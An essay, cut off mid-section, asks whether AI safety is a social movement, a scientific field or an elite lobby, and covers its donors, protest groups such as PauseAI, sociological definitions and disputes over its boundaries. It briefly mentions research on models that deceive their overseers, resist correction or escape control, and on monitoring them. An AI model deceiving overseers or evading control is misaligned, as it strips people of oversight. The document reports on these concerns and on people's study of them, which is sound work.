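# Whether AI safety is a social movement, a scientific field or an elite lobby

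## What is AI safety, and what do the three labels mean?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The term also covers the people who do this work: researchers, policy staff, campaigners, donors, and safety teams inside the companies that build the technology. Observers disagree about whether these people form a social movement, a scientific field, or a lobby run by a few rich donors. Each label comes with different expectations about how AI safety grows, whom it answers to, and how far officials should trust its warnings.

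The dispute over labels concerns AI safety in a narrow sense, the prevention of severe harm. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's chapter on the donors and organisations behind the work, describes a focus on catastrophe, including human extinction, from causes such as biological weapons, cyber warfare and AI systems that escape human control. Other people use the term more loosely. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) likens it to "election integrity", because everyone claims to support it but means something different by it.

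### The parts of AI safety

Technical research is the oldest part. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of AI safety's record on race, lists its specialisms as alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance. Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue what people intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained model produce its answers. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things. Control researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design monitoring and restrictions that would work even if it is. Governance researchers study rules and institutions. Their work overlaps with that of people in policy, who draft legislation, argue for independent audits and export controls, and sometimes take fellowships in congressional offices.

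Public advocates write open letters, demonstrate outside company offices and call for a pause in AI development. Donors pay for much of the research, policy work and advocacy. They also pay for what insiders call field-building, which means courses, fellowships and conferences that bring new people in.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers, and leading developers publish frameworks, often called "responsible scaling policies", that set out how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. According to *Whose Safety?*, AI safety's way of assessing catastrophic harm has shaped these documents. People disagree about whether the company teams belong in the same group as the protesters outside the companies' offices.

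### A short history

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute changed course in 2005, after its staff had realised that such a system might do people great harm or wipe them out. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to study all kinds of threats to human survival. Bostrom traded ideas with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade and drew on them for *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made AI risk much more widely known.

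Both institutes held that aligning an AGI with human values is an extremely hard technical problem, and that AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point. Critics faulted them because only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research. Even so, their connections and vocabulary, including the term "alignment", lasted. For example, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor.

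Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and calculation to look for the most effective ways of doing good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became a major cause through the movement's "longtermists". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that longtermists put protecting future generations from catastrophe near the top of their priorities.

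Much of AI safety's money and staff has come from effective altruism (EA), but the two are not the same. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money.

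Large donors arrived around 2015. Elon Musk gave to the new Future of Life Institute and helped to found OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that relies mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, soon became the largest funder of AI safety, with $330 million in grants by 2023. It changed its name on November 18, 2025, and in the announcement Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had "jumpstarted the field" from 2015 onward. (Campos and Schiff put the start of its AI risk programme a year later.)

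The people who became prominent with this funding were more hopeful than MIRI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both research scientists, expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to learn from experiments on real systems. Each led OpenAI's safety team for a while. Amodei then left to start Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals, and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

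AI safety suffered a setback in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ruined the reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the public face of EA and was later convicted of fraud. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which created an opening by turning a subject for specialists into news. Over the following months, Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, resigned from Google over his worries about the technology. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it. Funders then moved a larger share of their effort into policy, and some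 people who had until then written papers took up public protest.

### What the labels mean

A *social movement* is a network of people and groups who share an identity and act together, over time, in a conflict over social or political change. In the climate movement, for example, a student who skips school to march and a pensioner who blocks a road may never meet, but they see each other as on the same side, have opponents, and will probably protest again next year.

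A *scientific field* is a group of researchers who share problems, methods, standards and places to publish, and who judge one another's work. In seismology, for example, other seismologists decide whether to accept a claimed new way to forecast earthquakes, regardless of how much the public or a sponsor likes it.

An *elite lobby* is a small group with money or status that tries to influence policy through access to officials rather than mass support. A dozen property developers who persuade a planning minister over dinner to loosen limits on building heights are an elite lobby. The label describes only how a group seeks influence, so an elite lobby may still be asking for good policy.

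*Astroturf*, named after the brand of artificial grass, is a campaign that presents itself as grassroots while a concealed sponsor supplies its money, message or participants. A "smokers' rights" club is astroturf if a cigarette maker secretly pays for it, but not if the club discloses the funding. Calling a campaign astroturf therefore means saying that it falsely claims to be a social movement and has a hidden sponsor.

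### Who counts as AI safety

In social science, a study's "unit of analysis" is what it draws conclusions about, such as a person, an organisation or a network. The choice of unit can decide in advance which label seems to fit AI safety. A protester outside an AI company looks like part of a social movement, an interpretability researcher who publishes on the inner workings of models looks like part of a scientific field, and a donor-funded fellow who advises a senator looks like part of an elite lobby. All three work in AI safety, so the label for the whole depends on which of them one counts and how heavily.

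Sorting individuals does not quite solve this, because people move between categories. Yudkowsky founded a research institute, and the photograph at the top of Gyauch-Lewis's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) shows him protesting outside OpenAI's headquarters. There is also no membership list. Frazier's *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) describes a community that people belong to because they share certain concerns, without having to join anything, and compares it to a lump of play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last.

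Where scholars draw the boundaries of AI safety affects what they find. Campos and Schiff define their subject as those who work against extreme AI risk "through and with private philanthropy". Donors will inevitably be prominent in a group defined that way, and a safety engineer on Google's payroll fits it poorly. In the same chapter, they also call their subject a movement, a field and an elite-led project. For another much-cited study, an ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close-knit networks with a shared jargon, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). This is good evidence about the people who gather in such places, many of them effective altruists, but weaker evidence about a company's safety team or a crowd at a demonstration.

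How much weight each part of AI safety gets matters as much as where the boundary is drawn. The biggest grantmaker dominates the picture if the weighting is by money, and the most alarming speakers do if it is by press coverage. Olvera (2026) objects to the second in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*. She has taken part in effective altruism (EA) since 2017 and says outsiders judge it by its loudest minority, although many members, even some who work in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

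### AI ethics and other opposition to AI

Newcomers often confuse AI safety with its nearest neighbour, AI ethics. As a rule of thumb, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) associates AI ethics with people who focus on immediate impacts and AI safety with people who focus on existential threats. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. An AI ethics researcher would ask whether the model turns down black applicants more often than white ones with the same finances, and who is responsible if it does. An AI safety researcher would be more likely to ask whether a far more capable future model might deceive the people who oversee it.

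The two communities also have different origins. Campos and Schiff connect AI ethics to engineering ethics, philosophy and the social study of technology, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) adds that it gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. The same paper traces AI safety to work on alignment, often mathematical, and to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk.

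AI safety and AI ethics researchers share more concerns than their disputes suggest, including privacy, manipulation and independent auditing. But many in AI ethics regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that are already happening, while some in AI safety reply that extinction would be far worse than those harms. Particular episodes have worsened relations. When Hinton left Google in 2023, several AI ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted similarly when the company pushed out their colleague Timnit Gebru after a dispute over her paper on the problems of large language models. *Studying People to Study AI* cites the researchers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who distinguish four ways the camps now deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", in which people work across the divide without dropping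 their objections.

General opposition to AI is larger than both communities and much more mixed. Nolan and Forlini report a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. That is AI safety's central worry, but people who only express it to a pollster have not joined either community. Others act, but for different reasons. Engelfried's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) follows a campaign against data centres that is winning in both Republican and Democratic areas and has led to a statewide moratorium in New York. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) finds blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides, because construction unions build the sites. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes opposition from artists, housing campaigners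 and schoolchildren as well. Someone who fights a data centre because of her electricity bill may be a useful ally for AI safety, but she would still have that grievance if every AI system were perfectly safe.

### Who uses which label

Participants use two of the labels, "field" and "movement", depending on the occasion. Coefficient Giving speaks of a field. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told AFP at an EA conference in New York in October 2026 that EA is a movement of values and not of identity, in a story republished by eNCA. If AI safety is accepted as a field, its researchers gain university posts, journals, and officials who treat their warnings as expert findings, as other scientists do. Calling it a movement attracts volunteers and lets participants claim to speak for more people than those paid to work on it.

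Academics often prefer another term, "epistemic community", meaning a network of experts whose shared beliefs and recognised competence give them influence over policy. Ahmed and colleagues apply it to AI safety. A scholar using the term can take the expertise seriously and still ask who pays for it and which assumptions go unexamined. *Whose Safety?* uses both this term and "movement", and cites an argument by Gebru and Torres that AI safety's intellectual roots reach back to the eugenics tradition. There, "movement" means an ideology with followers, which is not what Wijesinghe meant. Critics from AI ethics would benefit if this meaning caught on, since AI ethics and AI safety compete for attention and funding.

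The left prefers the label "elite lobby". Gyauch-Lewis presents effective altruism (EA) as a doctrine that Silicon Valley's rich took up because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. Readers who accept this will argue about who owns AI rather than what it might do. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, seeks a similar shift without the insult. It says that those who hail AI as a saviour and those who fear it as an existential threat both miss the real questions of responsibility. Williams (2026) shares the fear of AI, but argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has grown too close to AI companies, and asks "humanists" to lead instead.

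Critics on the right mix their labels. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the *Daily Caller* of an "AI Doomsday Cartel", both of which suggest a lobby. The *New York Post* chose "wacky cult", which suggests a disreputable movement. Trump calls the fear of AI a hoax, and in September 2026, as his officials attacked EA in public, a memo with the phrase "AI-doom pipeline" circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The administration wants to avoid AI regulation, and Nolan and Forlini read the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. That anxiety is easier to dismiss if it seems to belong to a small sect rather than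 to 63% of Americans. Hostility to EA is not limited to the right, though. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor, with money in an AI company, who calls EA's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

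## Is AI safety a social movement?

AI safety contains a small social movement, but most people who work in AI safety do not belong to it. How small the movement seems depends on how one defines a movement, and sociologists mostly use two definitions.

The Italian sociologist Mario Diani defined a social movement in 1992 by comparing rival schools of research and keeping what they had in common. His definition has three requirements: a network of informal ties, a political or cultural conflict, and a shared identity. The first excludes a single organisation, however large. The second excludes volunteers who clear up after a flood, because they have no opponent. The third excludes a coalition whose members work together only to pass one bill, because they have an opponent but no shared identity.

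Charles Tilly, an American sociologist and historian, described social movements by what they do in public. They run campaigns, pressing claims on people in power for longer than a single event. They use a familiar repertoire of marches, petitions, vigils and pamphlets. They also repeatedly display their worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Clergy or mothers with children at the head of a march show worthiness, matching badges show unity, full streets show numbers, and people who turn out in the rain or go to prison show commitment.

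Scientists who fight a weapons programme for years through private letters, and who regard each other as comrades, would be a movement by Diani's definition but not by Tilly's.

### The groups that campaign in public

Vael Gates's November 2026 roundup of the grassroots groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, consists mostly of entries the groups wrote themselves, and nobody has independently checked their claims. Gates calls grassroots organisations "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded one of them and so is not a neutral judge, but the groups' financial disclosures are consistent with this assessment.

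PauseAI, the best-known AI safety campaign group, holds that nobody should build superintelligent systems until people know how to control them. In a funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group said that it had money only until October 2026. Its British branch was worse off. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* quoted the branch's statement that it had no funding beyond June, and asked whether this meant finding £25,000 within a month. The most ambitious funding scenario on PauseAI's website starts at €1.2 million. By contrast, Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, had reported raising more than $75 million by April 2026. PauseAI's local chapters might outlive its central office, since they run "mostly self-sufficiently", according to a comment under the funding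 appeal.

Stop AI is more confrontational. Its activists practise civil disobedience, which has led to arrests, and they parted ways with PauseAI over whether to break the law, as Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts. (Transformer is a publication that covers AI policy.)

Humans in Control, which Gates started in January 2026, is closer to a conventional American advocacy group. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, took over as executive director in August. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams, mainly in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. The group accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from founders or top executives. Its staff say that people have been willing to take part, but that it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay and build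 teams that can run without the staff.

AI safety protests remain small. In March 2026, a demonstration called Stop the AI Race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. AI-generated images of the event showed a dense crowd and a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, while the real signs included "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". In Britain, a protest in early 2026 drew about 300 people, according to a comment on *One year of PauseAI UK*.

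### Networks, conflict and identity

AI safety easily meets Diani's requirement of informal ties. Its early members found each other on mailing lists and the blog LessWrong, and people still move between groups without anyone's permission. Michaël Trazzi, for example, told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that he went to a PauseAI protest, found it too small and brief to put pressure on a company, and in 2025 spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He also held a fellowship for people who make videos about AI safety, and he organised Stop the AI Race, whose speakers included Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI's American branch, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI.

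Conflict is harder to establish. Those who protest outside AI companies' offices have an obvious opponent, but many safety researchers work for the same companies or are friends with people who do. Campos and Schiff repeat a comparison with a world in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends, and they suspect that these ties make it harder for the main organisations to fund anything hostile to the companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has similarly said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, complains that some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys. A researcher who joins Anthropic to make its models safer may be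 doing the right thing, but she is not in conflict with Anthropic in Diani's sense.

The protesters and some of the company researchers now have a common opponent in Leading the Future. Even this alliance is awkward, because Greg Brockman of OpenAI is one of Leading the Future's backers.

Shared identity is the weakest of Diani's three elements here. Elmore said in 2024 that her group's protests were often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Stop AI has criticised Yudkowsky, and one of its most prominent supporters is Émile Torres, who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". Torres wants to stop the same technology as Yudkowsky but would probably not agree that they belong to the same movement. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, points out that climate groups quarrel about tactics but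 all want to slow and then reverse warming. She is unsure whether people worried about AI could ever agree on such a simple aim.

Only part of AI safety therefore passes Diani's test. PauseAI, Stop AI, Humans in Control and the people around them pass despite their quarrels. A safety team at an AI company does not, and neither does a policy fellow who wants the companies' cooperation.

### Campaigns, repertoire and numbers

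The public wing of AI safety easily meets Tilly's first two requirements. Campaigners have demanded a pause since the open letter of 2023, so the campaign has lasted well beyond a single event. Their repertoire is also familiar. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI volunteer describes how a small chapter helps people lobby members of parliament. Volunteers share sample emails, compare the replies, and can bring an experienced colleague to their first meeting with a politician.

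Organisations that used to stay out of public campaigning have joined in. MIRI long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, but in November 2026 it launched a video campaign about extinction, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor advertising in New York, according to rcc (2026) in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. rcc complains that the video never defines superintelligence, so viewers who do not know the word may not follow it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed a group called Firebell, whose members would sign a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise", for example by talking to relatives at Thanksgiving or ringing real bells across a city at 8pm every night. She was still asking readers whether they would join.

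The displays are more uneven. Commitment is the most convincing, since several people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India have gone on hunger strike. Violence and the fear of it have damaged the display of worthiness. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence after that incident. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation.

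AI safety falls short of a social movement most clearly in its numbers. PauseAI UK claims that its protests double in size every seven months and imagines a march of a million people in Westminster. Starting from 300 people in early 2026, reaching a million would take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years, which puts the march in late 2032. Many of the likely marchers expect dangerous systems to arrive before then. A few small protests are also weak evidence that attendance will keep doubling, because some energetic organisers and their friends are enough to raise it from 75 people to 150 and then to 300.

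### An elite-led project

Campos and Schiff, who give the main academic answer to this question, classify AI safety as "an elite-led project" rather than a mass public movement. They concede that a movement existed when they wrote, but call it "still very small" and say that experts made up the overwhelming majority of participants. They think AI safety most resembles other elite-led efforts, such as the open-source internet and nuclear safety communities.

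They also offer an explanation. Climate and animal-welfare campaigners presented their causes early on as social problems, so they could ask everyone to do something, such as eat less meat, recycle at work or join a march. The founders of AI safety understood that AI could affect everybody, but they framed the danger as a set of technical problems for researchers to solve. The public can do little if progress depends on advanced computer science.

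Campos and Schiff think this has hurt AI safety. A cause with a few rich donors suffers if they are disgraced, as Bankman-Fried's fall showed. It also cannot easily use the methods of Henry Spira, an animal-welfare campaigner. Spira threatened the public image of companies such as Revlon with advertisements and demonstrations, while talking regularly with their employees, until the companies made the changes he wanted. AI safety has had many people who could talk with companies but very few who could put that kind of public pressure on them.

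Most of Campos and Schiff's evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, and for the size and make-up of the protests they rely on a single magazine article from that year. Yudkowsky and Soares, who did as much as anyone to frame the problem as a technical one, have since published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A professional climate organiser now runs one of the grassroots groups, and labour unions and churches have signed statements alongside PauseAI. But the crowd outside Anthropic in March 2026 still looked much as Campos and Schiff would have predicted, and its main demand, that each chief executive commit to pausing if all the others do, is one for people who already follow the subject closely. Their classification still fits AI safety as a whole, though it fits the politics that grew up around it in 2026 less well.

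### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Jack Hopkins' newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) gives his age as 27 and says he spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He therefore worked on making AI systems more capable, not on a safety team. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million.

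*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, responded publicly to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The two men agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. This kind of agreement is common in AI safety, which is why shared beliefs are poor evidence of a movement.

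Over the following weekend, some of the most powerful people in AI endorsed slowing its development. On Monday, Maria Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon would appear the next day at a "Pro-Human Assembly" alongside Senator Bernie Sanders, the leading figure of the American left, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, whose other listed speakers included Republican and Democratic members of Congress, union leaders, two actors, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, an evangelical leader, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. The list could serve as an example of what Tilly meant by worthiness.

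Coxon did not create this alliance. Bannon had already rallied opposition to a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, and Sanders had visited Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. In March, many of the same interests had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), among them the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations, and its co-founders include the businessman Frank McCourt and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

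By Diani's definition, this is a coalition but not yet a movement. The speakers had a common opponent but different grievances. Bannon attacked "the Oligarchs" in terms Sanders could have used. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed to an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data, while Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from chatbots and social media. Teachers don't join a movement when their union signs a declaration, and some may never have heard of the declaration.

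The effect on public opinion is harder to determine. A hundred million views don't show how many people the message persuaded, and Coxon's resignation coincided with a series of alarming cyberattacks that used AI. Unease was also widespread before September. In the spring, an NBC News poll had found that American voters' opinion of AI was, on balance, worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. So in September, attention and urgency probably increased more than basic attitudes changed. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written eleven weeks after the resignation, Rob Wiblin (2026) describes a "huge cascading shift" in attitudes that was still under way. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, and would like this to be true. But he also concedes that, although large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia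 think AI is advancing dangerously fast, the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

Sociologists have long known how wide this gap can be. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed a Dutch community before and after a huge peace demonstration in The Hague in 1983. About three-quarters of people sympathised with its aims, but only a few in every hundred went. The other sympathisers had not heard an invitation, did not care enough, or had something else to do that day. Still, in a large country where most people sympathise, a few in every hundred is a very large number. One percent of American adults is more than two and a half million people, while the protests described above drew a few hundred at most.

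A shift in opinion makes mobilisation much easier but does not amount to it. Organisers seem not to have caught up with public opinion by November 2026. Humans in Control scheduled a day of action for November 14, on which volunteers in towns and cities across the country would give presentations about AI risk. This was a sensible way to find recruits, most of whom the group had yet to find. Eleven days later, Gates wrote that too few people were acting on what was probably a short opportunity to slow AI down, and that the groups needed more money within weeks, not months.

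Another difficulty for organisers is that people who tell pollsters AI might destroy humanity worry more about their jobs and their children. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Organisers can start with the worries people already have, as Humans in Control does when it links job losses and surveillance to the loss of control over future systems. But people who join because they fear for their jobs may leave if someone offers to protect those jobs.

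### Whether to build a movement at all

Some people in AI safety do not want a mass movement. The fullest case against one is Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Leicht accepts that the public favours regulation and thinks this support is valuable, but he argues that trying to organise it would waste it.

Leicht's argument begins with the point that nobody knows yet which laws would make AI safe, and that the best guess changes with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power used in training, its demands would already have been unworkable when he wrote. A small group of experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but a movement can't, because its members joined for the sake of the demand and will see a change as betrayal. Its members also have no way to tell if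 they are winning. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

Leicht thinks populist causes take over a movement in this position, because anger at technology companies is easier to organise than worry about misaligned AI. Politicians then satisfy the movement's supporters with a law that regulates AI in some popular way but does little to prevent catastrophe.

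Leicht adds two arguments about reputation. First, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws, senators believed the opposition was genuine. Officials who know that donors have incubated a movement will discount it, and may then discount genuine opposition too. Second, radical protesters help moderates only when the public can tell the two groups apart, which is difficult if the same donors fund both. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists campaigning on copyright, or Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against sexual images of children.

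The most common reply is that lobbying by insiders has already been tried and has fallen short. Insiders could point to successes, including President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. Trump then rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Transformer concluded in April 2026 that relying on a few well-connected experts to get the industry regulated in private was not working. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls the reluctance to organise a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

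This shows that insiders lose when they lack public support, but a movement might not have saved Biden's order either, since Trump could cancel it with a signature. Insiders still had influence in 2026. The leaders who endorsed slowing down in September were the kind of people insiders had spent years talking to, and Coxon got his audience because he was an insider.

Other replies address specific risks. On polarisation, the LessWrong contributor garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that partisans who take up a popular cause gain from it without making the cause look worse. His evidence is a few anecdotes, such as one in which many right-wing users applauded when Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera. Climate change is a serious counterexample, and De Simone cites it as the outcome that PauseAI US must avoid "at all costs". On radicals, Rogers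 points to Insulate Britain, whose members infuriated drivers by blocking major roads. Her organisation says that the protests greatly raised the profile of home insulation and that more moderate groups then won policy changes.

Seven months after Leicht warned that radicals could discredit everybody, a man with links to PauseAI's chat server was accused of the kind of act he feared, an attack on Altman's home. Five months later, politicians of both parties were still willing to share a platform with the Future of Life Institute, so the damage to moderates cannot have been severe. Leicht's warning about capture has held up better. The alliance of September 2026 formed around jobs, children and the power of billionaires, and catastrophe was one of its many concerns.

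Much of the remaining disagreement is about how bad a clumsy law would be. Leicht wants a movement to support the right policy, and he is surely correct that crowds are bad at tracking thresholds for computing power. Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little, and that a badly designed rule will usually err by slowing AI down, which she wants anyway. She also thinks insiders treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that is dangerous to wake. If she is right about the stakes, a movement can be useful even with a slogan as crude as "stop", but Leicht's objection stands if the details decide whether a law helps at all.

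Time is a problem for both sides. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British abolitionists, who quickly changed the public's mind about slavery although it was deeply embedded in the economy. After they founded their committee in 1787, Parliament still took twenty years to ban the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery. Humans in Control is aiming for presidential action in early 2029. PauseAI answers that organisers cannot choose when the opportunity will come, but they can have a constituency ready when it does.

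## Is AI safety a scientific field?

AI safety includes a young scientific field that took most of its methods and venues from machine learning. Its researchers share tools and publish at conferences that other scientists respect. They agree much less about which problems belong to the field, and they rely on a few donors and companies for money and access to the systems they study.

There is no official checklist for a scientific field, but sociologists and philosophers mostly look for five things: agreed problems, shared methods, peer-reviewed venues, recognised training, and autonomy. Autonomy means that researchers, not their donors or employers, decide what counts as good work.

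The idea of autonomy comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bourdieu (1975), in *La spécificité du champ scientifique*, described science as a competition for authority in which the producers tend to have no clients except their competitors. A mathematician's proof, unlike a baker's bread, goes mainly to others in the same profession. In Bourdieu's account, scientists can be self-interested, but they have to win recognition from rivals who can judge their work.

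Bourdieu (1991), in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, distinguished two kinds of scientific authority. Peers grant one kind to people who solve problems the field considers legitimate. Institutions grant the other, for example by making someone a professor. The less autonomy a field has, the more easily people who merely control its jobs and money can pass for scientific authorities.

### Which problems belong to it

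Researchers use "alignment", AI safety's central term, for at least three aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes getting a model to do what its users want, keeping deployed systems from worsening social trends such as polarisation, and keeping a future system from pursuing goals of its own against human interests. These aims can conflict. For example, people who worry about reliability or misinformation will welcome a way to make a chatbot invent fewer facts, but someone who worries about an AI takeover may not, because a more competent model may also be better at deceiving its overseers. The paper suggests separate reviewer pools and conferences for each aim. That might make reviews fairer, but if researchers need separate reviewers, they are close to working in separate fields.

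The boundaries of AI safety as a whole are just as unclear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the obvious definition, the "Safety Conception": research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many AI safety researchers would agree with it. By this definition, a study of racial bias in a hiring model is AI safety research, but many researchers and organisations treat such work as marginal and reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which would leave out philosophical work on why an intelligent agent might seek power.

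Philosophers call the definition that people profess their "manifest" concept and the rule they actually follow their "operative" concept. A restaurant may say it requires smart dress while its doorman turns away anyone in trainers, however smart the rest of their outfit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety researchers to follow the definition they profess. Their best argument is that much of the technical work has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both bomb-making instructions and hate speech because its training text contained such things. Two teams could therefore run similar experiments, and only the team that mentioned advanced future systems would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would like the two kinds of research to share conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

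AI safety could still coherently limit itself to catastrophic risks, as oncology limits itself to cancer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that funders should rank projects by how much harm they would prevent, with no automatic preference for catastrophe, and they suspect that preventing catastrophe would not rank first. But someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone could apply the same ranking and still favour the narrow field. Although Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to where AI safety draws its boundaries, they say it is clearly a discipline, by which they mean a recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study one subject.

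People who count AI safety papers also have to decide what belongs in the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers collected by late 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction. The review concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues ordinary safety engineering. But "robust" was one of its search terms, which would have brought in many papers on noisy data whose authors may not have thought they were working on AI safety. *Whose Safety?* put the robustness of narrow models in a separate category called reliability. A paper on mislabelled data could therefore count as AI safety in the first survey but not in the second.

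### Kuhn and the missing paradigm

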